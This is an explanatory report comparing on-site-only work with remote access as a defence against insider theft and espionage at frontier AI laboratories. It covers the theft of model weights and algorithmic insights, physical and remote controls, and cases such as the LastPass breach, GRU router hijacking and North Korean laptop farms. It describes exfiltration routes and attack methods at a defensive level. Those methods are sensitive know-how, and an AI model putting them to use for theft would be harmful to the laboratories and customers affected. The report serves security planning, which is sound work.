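# Whether Mandatory On-Site Work Reduces Insider and Espionage Risk Compared with Remote Access

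## What does on-site-only work mean, and which threats is it meant to reduce?

An on-site-only rule allows staff to do certain work only from premises that their employer controls. Governments have long applied such rules to their most secret intelligence, and some plans for protecting frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would extend them to the most sensitive AI research. The rules aim to make theft harder, both for employees acting alone and for foreign intelligence services working through them. However, researchers who cannot work from home or while travelling lose time and flexibility.

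The alternative is telework, which NIST (2020), the US government's standards institute, defines as the ability of an organisation's employees, contractors, business partners and other users to work from places other than its facilities. Most teleworkers rely on remote access, which means reaching the organisation's non-public computing resources from outside its facilities. The definition depends on who runs the building, so a supplier's well-guarded headquarters counts as remote, as does a hotel room. *FITRE*, a study by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, also counts contractors as remote if they work at another organisation's site, often a sensitive one, and have little contact with their own employer.

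Unlike an attendance policy, which sets how often staff come to the office, an on-site-only rule controls what they can access when they are elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an attendance policy that requires staff to be in the office about 25% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. In August 2026 the company told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days because its security contractor had warned that the guards might strike.

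### What a thief would take

Two kinds of secret matter most at an AI laboratory, and they differ a great deal in size.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes huge amounts of computing, data and expertise. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that work and expense, and needs only enough computing power to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. However, a frontier model's weights are large; RAND put them at terabytes in 2024 and expected them to grow. Transferring one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, which gives defenders a chance to notice the theft.

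An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the term to everything from a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The report measures the value of such insights by the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen model is useful as it is, but a thief with the necessary computers and engineers can use a stolen insight to improve every model they train afterwards.

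Insights are also much easier to carry. They are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are very short. Experts the RAND team consulted said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design used in modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

The usual word for getting a secret out is exfiltration. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from a software security foundation, uses NIST's definition, the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". That definition works well for a copied file but is a poor fit for a researcher who remembers a training method and describes it over dinner. Exfiltration here therefore means moving protected information out of the organisation's control by any route, including memory.

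### Four ways of working

Between a kitchen table and a vault there are many possible arrangements. Four of them cover most of the range.

Under the least restrictive arrangement, an employee works at home on any device, perhaps a personal laptop, which may then hold company files and the software that opens them. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)*, point out that an employer can make staff agree to secure their own computers but generally cannot enforce the agreement automatically. Some of those computers will carry malware when they connect.

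In a stricter form of home working, a managed device (a computer that the employer owns, configures and monitors) serves only as a display. The work runs on a server, which sends images of the screen to the device. Some of these systems destroy the virtual desktop at the end of each session and give the next user a clean one. If the employer has also disabled downloads, files stay on the server, but the worker can still read the screen or photograph it with a phone.

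Compared with remote work, an ordinary office usually adds little more than a door with a badge reader, colleagues nearby and a network that the company runs. People still keep their phones with them, browse the internet and take their laptops home in the evening.

A secure room has controlled entry and approved equipment, and bans personal devices. The US government uses sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) for its most sensitive intelligence. For AI research that needs higher levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures such as biometric entry, soundproofing, shielding against radio signals, no wireless internet, and screening of people as they leave. For the most sensitive material, they would also require two people to be present.

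| Arrangement | Who controls the room | Who controls the computer | Where files sit | Personal phone in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, any device | Worker | Often the worker | Often on the worker's computer | Yes |
| Home, display-only managed device | Worker | Employer | On the employer's servers | Yes |
| Ordinary office | Employer | Usually the employer | On servers and often on laptops | Usually |
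| Secure room | Employer | Employer | On approved equipment | No |

The table shows why "on-site versus remote" is a muddled comparison, since it mixes where the person sits with which controls come with the place. A laboratory that moved its staff from personal laptops at home into a secure room would change every column at once. If thefts then fell, nobody could tell whether the room, the computers, or the ban on phones was responsible. Location and controls can also have opposite effects on risk. A display-only device at home may keep files off the worker's computer more reliably than an office laptop does.

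The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, adding material on how hybrid and remote work each change an organisation's control over physical and digital access, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported.

Office workers are usually at a distance from the secrets too. RAND recommends keeping model weights only on servers, not on laptops, and those servers are normally in a data centre that may be hundreds of kilometres from the researcher's desk. Someone at headquarters therefore connects over a network, much as someone at home does, but the first part of the office connection runs over the company's own equipment rather than through a home router and the public internet.

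Souppaya and Scarfone advise employers to assume that outside networks are hostile, and they hold that encryption and mutual authentication (each end proving its identity to the other) can reduce the danger but not remove it. They add that every form of remote access to an internal system raises the risk of a break-in, because outsiders can try to use it too. An employer that shuts off remote access therefore gains some security even if all its staff are honest, but it gains much less if it orders staff back on site and leaves remote access running.

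Only an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, enforces on-site work without a separate rule, because staff cannot reach the system from home.

### Five threats

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, suppliers and repair staff as well as employees. The threat is that an insider will misuse their access, or that someone else will use the insider to gain that access. CISA defines espionage as covert or illicit spying to obtain confidential information for military, political, strategic or financial advantage.

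Insider risk and espionage risk only partly overlap. An engineer who copies files to impress a new employer is an insider but isn't working with a spy, and a foreign agency that breaks in over the internet may never need an insider. This section treats five threats separately because work location could affect each one differently.

- An employee decides to steal, for money, out of a grievance or to get ahead in a career. At home nobody is there to see them photograph a screen, while in an office a colleague might, and in a secure room they have no phone to do it with.
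- An outsider recruits or coerces an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction among the methods. Working at home gives the recruiter a private place in which to direct the employee, or even to sit beside them at the screen, though the first approach can happen anywhere.
- An impostor gets hired, under a false identity or as an agent whom a rival or a foreign state has placed. A remote employee may never have to meet anyone at the company, whereas one who reports to an office must at least appear in person and match their documents.
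- An outsider takes over a worker's device or home network, and the worker knows nothing about it. Equipment in a home or a hotel is easier to steal or tamper with, and the employer's own network defences do not surround it.
- A careless worker exposes something by mistake or by ignoring the rules. Outside the office there are more strangers who might see a screen or pick up a lost laptop.

Some kinds of carelessness are specific to on-site work. One of CISA's examples of negligence is letting a stranger follow an employee through a secure entrance, which can happen only at a site that has one. CISA lists accidents separately, and one of its examples, emailing a sensitive document to a competitor after mistyping the address, can happen as easily in the office as at home.

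These threats are unlikely to be equally serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on twenty specialists in AI and security, and the workshop participants consistently put human intelligence (the recruitment, placement and coaxing of people) at the top of their concerns. They worried in particular about employees who unintentionally reveal information in casual talk or conference presentations. This is expert judgement, not a count of incidents, but it suggests a limit on what any on-site rule can do. Staff who spend the whole day in a secure room still go home, meet friends and change jobs. Former employees take what they remember with them, and the experts rated them as a feasible source of leaks even for the least capable attackers.

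The same report does identify weaknesses specific to distributed work. Homes, coworking spaces, conference venues and travel are less physically secure than a controlled facility, and attackers there can read a screen over someone's shoulder, tamper with a device or steal it. There is therefore a reasonable case that location matters for some types of attack. It is strongest for attacks on equipment and screens, and weakest for the disclosure of information that people remember.

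### Attackers and security levels

The strength of the attacker matters as well as the route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which RAND defined in 2024. OC1 is roughly one person of limited skill with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000, and OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. RAND also puts insiders in OC3 because, although they have far fewer resources than a criminal gang, they start with access, and a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. OC4, the standard operation of a leading state agency, has about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. OC5 is a state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe the protection that model weights would need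 against each class, and ISL1 to ISL5 do the same for algorithmic insights. Each class has all the capacities of the ones below it, so a state agency can also use an insider, who is then far more dangerous than the same employee acting alone.

### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of location, one would compare the same researchers doing the same tasks on site and remotely. Managed devices, activity logs and file permissions would stay the same, because an employer can have them in either setting. An employer cannot realistically impose guards, a phone ban or exit searches in a private home, so any protection these give counts in favour of an on-site-only rule. This applies only where the employer adopts them, and an ordinary office often has no phone ban or exit searches.

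The question is how much the risk of theft changes when the same people do the same tasks on site instead of remotely, with other controls held equal. Nobody appears to have tested this at a frontier AI laboratory, and the wider research is thin. The MITRE team found no earlier work that had explicitly examined insider threats in remote working, and judged the statistics on real attacks in such settings to be poor. The existing evidence, from espionage trials to corporate thefts, mostly comes from organisations that differed in their staff, secrets and controls as well as in where people worked.

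## What does physical presence add that remote controls cannot?

Some protections work only if the worker is in a particular room, while others seem to require this only because employers usually provide them in buildings. We can distinguish the two by identifying, for each protection, which of the five threats it reduces, what an employer could use instead for staff at home, and what that substitute would miss.

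### Who is at the keyboard

A guard or fingerprint reader at the door confirms that the person coming in is the one who received the badge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, specifies mantraps for the most sensitive AI facilities. These small vestibules with interlocking doors and sensors prevent people from following someone else through an open door and from sharing credentials.

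Door checks work mainly against impostors. They also help when an outsider has taken over an employee's account, because a stolen password does not get the outsider into the building.

An employer can require two checks for staff who work at home. The worker plugs in a hardware security key, a small device whose secret is very hard to copy, and the employer's systems check that the company issued the laptop and that its software is in an approved state. Anthropic listed both hardware keys and device authorisation among its protections in May 2025. Together they stop most attackers who have only a password, but they establish only that somebody has the right key and the right laptop. The employee might have quietly passed the job to a stranger, or might be working with a recruiter sitting beside them. A fingerprint or a video call can confirm who is there at login, but not for the hours that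 the session then runs.

Much of the benefit of physical presence doesn't require daily attendance. If new staff have to appear once with their documents and collect their laptop and key in person, the employer knows that the person exists and matches the papers. Daily attendance also assures the employer that the same person keeps turning up. Neither helps against an agent who applies under their own name with genuine qualifications. Physical access controls can also fail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recall a case in which attackers posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers, which record what people type.

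### What colleagues notice

People who share a workplace can see what their colleagues do, such as photographing a screen or reading papers on another team's desk, and can notice when a colleague changes. *Insider Threat Risk Assessment and Telework* (Toriello-Fite, 2021), a student essay published by a US defence training centre, lists financial distress, suspicious gains, odd hours and unusual foreign travel among the signs to look for. Line managers are often the first to notice unusual behaviour, according to the *Ongoing Personnel Security Infographic* (2015) from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

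Physical presence is relevant to employees who decide to steal and those who have been recruited or are being threatened, and less so to careless ones. NPSA's *Remote and Overseas Working* warns that employers cannot directly supervise remote staff, so security or welfare concerns may go unchecked. It adds that remote workers may feel lonely and out of the loop, and that such disaffection can increase the risk of malicious activity. If so, presence affects the motive for theft as well as the opportunity.

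The usual replacement is user activity monitoring, software that records what people do on their work devices. Toriello-Fite recommends a form that learns each user's normal pattern of activity and flags departures from it. The software can immediately reveal activity that a colleague at the next desk would probably miss, such as a researcher opening a dozen unfamiliar code repositories in one morning. But an employer can run the same software in an office, so it isn't an advantage of remote work.

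Remote monitoring also misses some risks. Toriello-Fite quotes a complaint by ObserveIT, a monitoring company, that virtual desktop logs do not help security teams catch misuse by authorised users as it happens, because the teams have to work out what happened from several hard-to-read records. ObserveIT had a commercial interest in making this complaint, and better software could solve the problem. But even better logs will not show a phone held up to the screen, a visitor in the room, or an employee who has looked frightened all week.

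Bringing people into one building gives an employer more opportunities to observe their behaviour, but this prevents very little unless colleagues report what they see and a manager acts. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, NPSA's predecessor, studied insider cases and found that many of the insiders' behaviours and problems "were noticed but went unaddressed" (quoted in City Security Magazine's *Insider Threat*). The Centre blamed a general lack of management supervision.

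### A second person

Two-person integrity is a stronger form of observation because it gives someone a duty to watch. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard would require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in a room with access to the most sensitive material. An employee who wanted to steal would then need an accomplice or a distraction. An employee under duress would also have a witness, and an outsider could not sit down next to them unseen.

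A remote employer can come close to this with two-party approval, where the system carries out a sensitive action only after a second person agrees to it. One version splits a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can unlock the data alone. Anthropic grants high-privilege access to model weights for a limited period after a peer approves it, so an attacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights. The two people can be in different countries. Two-party approval may be the better defence against account takeover, since a second person in the room would not see malware using their colleague's session.

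Approval covers only the request, however. An approver who lets a researcher read a document does not see whether the researcher photographs it. Anthropic's 2025 standard excludes the hardest cases from its scope: insiders who already have access to the systems that process weights, or who can request it. An approver who routinely grants plausible requests would not stop these insiders.

Both arrangements fail if the two people collude. NIST, whose control text Thiergart and colleagues build on, advises employers to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. A second person in the room is a further drawback when the secret is an insight, because that person may learn it from the same screen.

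### Phones, cameras and the size of the secret

A ban on personal devices removes cameras, microphones and radios from the room. It hinders employees who mean to steal and those who work for someone else. It also protects against outsiders who take over an innocent employee's phone, since they can use it to listen to a meeting. An employer cannot enforce such a ban at home, where the phone is only one of several devices. The UK government's *Guidance 1.4* (2024), on working remotely with classified information, warns that smart devices might pick up a conversation, and that housemates, friends and family might overhear it.

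Software can stop the laptop itself from making copies. Microsoft's *Enable screen capture protection in Azure Virtual Desktop & Windows 365* explains how to tighten a display-only session by blocking or hiding the remote content in screenshots and screen sharing. The employer can also turn off the clipboard, printing and the connection to the laptop's own drives. On Apple computers, the screen-capture block may not work against some native applications.

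None of this stops someone from photographing the screen with a separate camera. To discourage this, Microsoft offers watermarks, which are QR codes across the remote screen that contain the session's connection ID, the device's ID and the time. An administrator who obtains a photograph can scan the code and trace the session. Microsoft warns that there is "no guarantee" that watermarks or capture blocking will protect content from someone who photographs the screen. Watermarks also can't help trace a leak until the photograph is found, and a rival laboratory that quietly uses a stolen method has no reason to show anyone the picture.

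How much the camera matters depends on how big the secret is. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, which makes one terabyte. A photographed screen holds about 5 kilobytes of text. Then:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000 bytes per photograph = 200 million photographs

200 million photographs × 5 seconds each = 1 billion seconds, or about 32 years

The estimate is low because weights are not readable text, and writing each byte as two ordinary characters would double the number of photographs. Even someone who worked a hundred times faster would need about four months without a break, with meaningless characters on the screen the whole time. A 10-kilobyte training recipe, by contrast, takes two photographs.

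The code that puts an insight into practice falls between these extremes. A training pipeline of 20,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, comes to 800 kilobytes, or 160 photographs at 5 kilobytes of text each.

| What the thief wants | Size | Photographs | Time at one every 5 seconds | Time through an egress limit of 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 10 kilobytes | 2 | 10 seconds | Less than a tenth of a second |
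| Training pipeline | 800 kilobytes | 160 | About 13 minutes | About 6 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 200 million | About 32 years | About 93 days |

A camera ban therefore protects insights far more than it protects weights. It probably helps most with material like the pipeline, which is too long to memorise but short enough for an employee to photograph during a coffee break. The ban does less for the shortest insights than the table suggests. An expert who has read a ten-kilobyte recipe (under 2,000 words) twice may be able to reconstruct the important part at home.

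The last column shows the reverse pattern for egress limits. At an illustrative one megabit per second, the weights take three months to leave, while the recipe is gone before anyone could react. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes preliminary controls of this kind. Because the weights are so large, stealing them creates unusual outbound traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. They point out that this works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

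An egress limit restricts the data leaving the servers that hold the weights, so it applies whether the researcher works on site or at home. However, a remote desktop sends out a continuous stream of screen images, which can easily need more than one megabit per second. To allow for that stream, a laboratory would have to put the weights behind an inner boundary with a tight limit and leave the researchers' desktops outside it. It would need much the same design for office staff, since most of them also reach the servers over a network.

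### What people carry out

Exit screening means searching people and bags when they leave a secure area. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include checks for drives, printouts and photographs, using bag inspections or walk-through detectors. These searches reduce deliberate theft, whether employees act alone or for someone else, and catch confidential printouts left in bags by mistake.

For staff at home, the nearest substitute for a search is a display-only session, which leaves no company files in the house. This arguably protects files better than a search does, because guards miss things and a terabyte now fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. But the worker can still take notes or photographs, and a search protects better against those.

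Memory cards also offer a way around egress limits on weights. These limits apply to the network, so they don't slow down a person who can attach storage directly to a server or walk away with one of its disks. The people best placed to do that are data-centre technicians and others who handle the machines, and they have to be on site anyway. Physical access therefore creates a risk that remote access does not, and exit screening partly addresses it. Ordering researchers back to headquarters doesn't affect this threat unless they also gain access to the server hall.

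### The device and its surroundings

An outsider who wants to tamper with a computer that never leaves a guarded building has to get inside first, but if an employee takes the computer home, the outsider can wait until the employee goes away for a weekend. The main threat here is an outsider who secretly takes over a worker's device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that capable states can get at devices left in hotel rooms, and that countries often examine travellers' devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection. USB cables with hidden chips that give an attacker access sell for as little as $180.

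A hardware-backed device check is the main remote defence. When the computer starts, a protected chip measures the software that loads and signs the result, and the employer's server refuses the connection if the measurement is wrong. Altered system software will usually fail this test, but an unfamiliar cable, a replaced monitor or a small camera on a bookshelf can capture a secret without changing anything the chip measures.

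Despite this gap, governments allow some sensitive work outside the office. *Guidance 1.4* permits remote work at OFFICIAL and SECRET, the lower two of Britain's three classification levels, but warns that it brings more exposure to tampering and to targeted compromise by hostile actors. Its conditions suggest what protection an office normally provides. Staff who work on SECRET material at home should consult their security team before builders come to renovate. Those who work elsewhere, such as in a hotel, must remove the security token from a SECRET laptop whenever they step away from it, and keep the laptop with them or in a tamper-evident container. Much of the protection therefore depends on the employee's judgement, which is unreliable if the employee is careless and offers no protection if the employee is dishonest.

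Inside a compound, an employer can run its cables through hardened conduit and fit them with alarms. For home traffic it has to rely on encryption, which is enough against most attackers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They therefore ask for physical protection of the cables that carry traffic from the systems holding model weights out of a secure zone, even though that traffic is already encrypted.

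Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that a nearby attacker may be able to read. Shielding a room against this requires slow, expensive construction, and there is no practical equivalent for a private home.

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about acoustic damping, shielded compartments and similar measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth their cost, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against nation-states. Part of the disagreement may come from the attackers each group has in mind, since a laboratory worried about criminals has much less need for a shielded room than one that expects a top-priority state operation.

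### Air gaps

An air gap rules out remote access by definition, so an outsider cannot break in over the internet or operate a hijacked laptop from abroad. A dishonest employee also loses the simplest way to send files out.

The closest remote work can come to using an on-site network with no outside connection is a display-only session through a single guarded gateway, with tight limits on what passes in either direction. Even a very well defended gateway is a computer that strangers can reach, and one undiscovered flaw in it could let someone in from anywhere in the world. A network with no outside connection does not have this vulnerability.

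Air gaps can also be breached. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the security company ESET identified 17 families of malware, over 15 years, that used USB devices to get into air-gapped networks. In the Stuxnet attack on industrial control systems, a mechanic allegedly plugged in the infected device. Such attacks need someone on site, whether or not that person knows the device is infected. An air gap therefore turns some of the outsider threat into an insider threat, and it needs to be combined with strict control of removable media and visitors.

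In the network that Thiergart and colleagues describe, staff can work outside headquarters in remote offices connected by encrypted links, provided that each office meets the same physical standard.

### Deterrence

NPSA's *Security Investigations Quick Guide* advises employers to make it known that they investigate thoroughly and impose discipline, since this may deter insiders. Employers can tell staff this wherever they work, and can reinforce it with visible watermarks and monitoring that staff know about.

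Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe another option, the canary trap, in which the employer circulates slightly altered versions of a document or training recipe and watches for them outside the company. A version that turns up there helps identify who leaked it. This works equally well for remote employees, and it can work even when someone leaks a photograph or recites the material from memory, if the altered detail survives. However, the false detail must not mislead honest researchers, and such a detail may be hard to find in a recipe where small settings matter.

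Physical presence probably adds some deterrence. In a secure room, a thief risks being seen in the act or stopped at the exit, whereas at home they know that nobody is watching the room. Attendance also puts an impostor within reach of the police, a serious drawback for someone who could otherwise work from a country that does not extradite. Both points are plausible guesses about how people weigh risks, and NPSA itself goes no further than "may". Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, and it should matter least for an employee whose family a foreign service is threatening, because they already have something worse to fear than dismissal.

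### Presence and what comes with it

Several of these protections have little to do with where the worker sits, and an ordinary office lacks most of the others.

| Protection | What it depends on | Does an ordinary open-plan office have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at the door | The worker coming in person | Usually, by badge |
| Notice by colleagues | Other people nearby | Partly |
| Two people always present | Other people nearby, and a rule | No |
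| Ban on phones and cameras | The employer's control of the room | No |
| Exit screening | The employer's control of the room | No |
| Shielding and protected cables | The construction of the building | No |
| Air gap | The design of the network | No |
| Managed devices, activity monitoring, two-party approval, egress limits | Systems that work at any location | If the employer has them, and equally at home |

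Presence itself accounts for the first two rows and some of the deterrence. The protections in the next five rows require premises that the employer controls, or are at least far easier to arrange there, but someone also has to buy the lockers, hire the guards and accept the inconvenience. The protection in the last row would be just as strong if all staff worked from home.

An order to return to an open-plan office therefore adds much less security than people might expect from the phrase "on-site only". It hinders impostors and makes it harder for a recruiter to sit beside an employee at the screen. If the laptops stay in the building overnight, it also protects them from burglars and hotel staff. But employees still carry their phones, so the two photographs of the training recipe remain about as easy to take, except that a colleague might notice.

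A 2016 experiment suggests that having colleagues around is a poor defence against someone reading a screen. White-hat hackers, who test security with permission, tried to collect sensitive information by looking around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. According to results cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment had no comparison group of home workers, so it cannot show that offices are worse than homes.

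An office can give an insider more to steal. A remote employee sees the documents and meetings that their own work requires, while someone in the building also passes whiteboards, overhears other teams and can enter empty rooms. US authorities have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). An ordinary office does not search people for such devices at the entrance.

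A laboratory can get most of the available protection for weights from egress limits, two-party approval and tight control of the few people who touch the servers, none of which depends on where researchers work. An air gap adds more protection against the strongest states. Protection for insights comes mainly from a secure room where phones are banned, people are searched and a second person is present, though this does nothing about what people remember. The room does not have to be at headquarters. A researcher who lives far away could use one in their own city with little loss of protection, although the people around them might not know them well enough to notice a change in their behavior.

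## How have attackers exploited remote work?

Remote work gives outsiders more to attack. They have exploited employees' own computers, home routers, the gateways that let staff into company networks, and hiring processes in which nobody may ever meet the new recruit in person. An on-site-only rule would have blocked some of these attacks, but in several cases a cheaper measure would have worked nearly as well.

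### A home computer at LastPass

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022 an attacker took over a LastPass engineer's home computer and used it to reach the backups of the company's customer database.

The attack began on a different machine, a software developer's company-issued laptop. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), in which Britain's data protection regulator fined the company's UK arm £1.2 million, describes how someone compromised the laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. The code included one of the keys to the backups, which was encrypted. To use it, the attacker needed a decryption key and an access key for the Amazon cloud storage that held the backups. Only four senior engineers had the decryption key, which they kept in their work vaults.

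LastPass's chief executive confirms in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023) that the attacker used information from the first theft to choose targets for the next. According to a fuller company statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the attacker targeted one of the four engineers at home because strong security controls protected LastPass's own data centres.

That engineer ran Plex, a media-streaming program, on a personal desktop computer. The attacker used a serious, already publicly known flaw in the installed version to install a keylogger and record the engineer's master password. The password opened both the engineer's personal vault and the work vault because LastPass let its staff link the two. The attacker got past the second login check with a stolen cookie, a small file that marks a browser as already trusted. The work vault held both missing keys.

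LastPass responded to the first theft by replacing its storage access keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attacker could still open the engineer's vault and exported its contents on 20 August. Between 19 August and 22 September, the attacker copied the backups, which included the email addresses of 1.6 million British customers and their stored passwords, which remained encrypted. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert in mid-October. Staff were unsure who should deal with it, and LastPass's security team did not hear of it for another 18 days.

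If the work vault had opened only from company premises, the stolen password and cookie would have been useless to someone elsewhere. An attendance policy would have made no difference, because an engineer who spends five days a week in the office can still open a vault at home in the evening. LastPass already allowed remote access to its internal network only from company laptops, but employees could open the vaults, which held the keys, in a web browser on any computer.

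The ICO's remedy was to restrict such vaults to company-managed devices that run only approved software. It judged that this would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, because the developer in the first theft was using a company-issued laptop. LastPass has since banned linked vaults for staff, issued company devices to all employees and given them hardware login keys.

Managed devices would probably have been enough to stop this attack, at far less cost than bringing the engineers on site. The remaining weakness was the cloud storage, which accepted valid keys from someone outside the company. The LastPass attacker had about five weeks to copy data. An AI laboratory that keeps model weights in the cloud has the same weakness. An employer can configure storage to refuse requests from outside its own network, whether its engineers work on site or remotely.

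### The home router

An attacker can also take over the router an employee's computer connects through, rather than the computer itself. In April 2026 the FBI and partner agencies in 15 other countries described such a campaign by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) dates the campaign to at least 2024.

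The method exploits the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. When someone types in a website's name, their computer looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server, usually the one set on the router. The GRU broke into poorly secured routers and changed that setting to servers it controlled. It could then see the name of every site that a laptop or phone using the router looked up.

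The GRU only watched most victims. It gave a few of them false addresses, so that a person trying to open Outlook webmail reached a Russian server posing as Microsoft's. The browser then warned that the site's certificate, its proof of identity, was invalid. If the person clicked through the warning, the GRU could read everything that passed, including email and login tokens. A service issues these tokens after someone has completed every login step, so, as Krebs on Security (2026) points out, the attackers could enter an account without obtaining a password or a one-time code. Because they used no malware, a hardware-backed check of the laptop would have found nothing wrong.

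Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) reports that malicious DNS servers affected more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices. It identifies remote and hybrid employees' equipment as a danger to employers even when the employers' own networks are secure. Microsoft saw the GRU intercept traffic from only some of the affected organisations, and interception worked only when people ignored a security warning.

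On-site work avoids the home router, but a managed laptop can get most of the same benefit if it sends all its traffic, including address lookups, through an encrypted tunnel to the employer, and if its browser blocks sites with invalid certificates instead of letting the user decide. The FBI recommends similar measures, namely virtual private networks (VPNs), which provide such a tunnel, and hardened application settings. It also suggests that employers offer staff an incentive to replace outdated equipment. These measures cost much less than providing a desk in a guarded building.

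States also hijack home routers, whatever the owner's job, to make their own traffic appear to come from an ordinary household. HaystackID's *The router on the shelf is now a national security problem* reports an April 2026 advisory in which twelve agencies from nine countries warned that China-linked groups now rely on very large networks of compromised home and small-office devices. A laboratory cannot prevent this by bringing its staff back on site, because the routers belong to people outside the laboratory.

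An on-site-only rule makes it less useful for attackers to disguise themselves by logging in through household connections, because a company that allows no remote access can refuse all such logins. A company with hundreds of people working from home expects these logins and has to identify the false ones by other signs.

### The gateway

Remote staff usually enter the company's network through a VPN gateway, a device at the edge of the network that checks who is connecting and sets up an encrypted connection. Attackers can probe the gateway at any hour.

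Estimates of how often attackers succeed in exploiting remote work vary widely by source. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reported that At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, found VPNs were the entry point in 73% of the ransomware attacks in its 2025 claims where it could identify one, up from 38% in 2023. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, gives much lower numbers, based on more than 22,000 breaches from many contributors.

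| Source | Finding | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on At-Bay's claims | 87% began at some remote access service | Ransomware claims |
| Help Net Security, on At-Bay's claims | 73% began at a VPN | Ransomware intrusions with a known entry point |
| Verizon | About 16% involved a VPN as a route of attack | "System intrusion" breaches, the more complex kind |
| Verizon | 5% involved a network device, up from 1.5% a year earlier | Breaches where the type of equipment is known |

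The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Ransomware gangs scan the internet for gateways with known flaws and attack any they find, and At-Bay's highest figures count only these attacks on its own customers. One in three of its ransomware claims involved equipment from a single maker, SonicWall. The figures show that gateways are a weak point, but not how often spies use them to steal research. Even among Verizon's system-intrusion breaches, 88% had a financial motive and 12% were espionage.

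Switching off the gateway would close this route, but branch offices, suppliers and engineers who repair systems overnight may depend on it.

Organisations could instead fix flaws promptly, but they often fail to. Verizon found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on their systems that the US government lists as already being exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. In the previous year's report, Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed about 54% of vulnerabilities in gateways and similar edge devices, according to SecurityWeek.

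Attackers are also getting help from AI. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had taken action against for malicious use of its models. Of the AI-assisted techniques these users sought for getting into systems, 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Verizon found that most AI-assisted techniques were already well known. Even so, a 43-day delay is dangerous if attackers can apply them faster.

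A frontier laboratory could patch faster than the median organisation, but it could not patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and a leading state agency can afford to find or buy such flaws. The case for on-site work is stronger here than it was for the home computer or the router, because patching, the cheaper measure, fails against the attackers who would most want the weights. As a compromise, the laboratory could keep the gateway for email and ordinary documents but not connect it to the systems that hold weights or the most sensitive research. Only the people who work on those systems would then have to come in.

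### The hired impostor

The attacks described so far all start with an honest employee, but North Korea has placed its own people on company payrolls, and their salaries help to fund the state. A worker abroad applies for a remote job under an American's stolen identity, passes the interviews by video, and asks the employer to send the work laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there switches it on and installs software that lets the worker control it from overseas, so the new recruit seems to be working from an American home.

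Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her house in Arizona. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The US Justice Department said at the time that the scheme had used the stolen identities of 68 people to defraud 309 American businesses and had brought in more than $17 million. Investigators had seized over 90 laptops from her home. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

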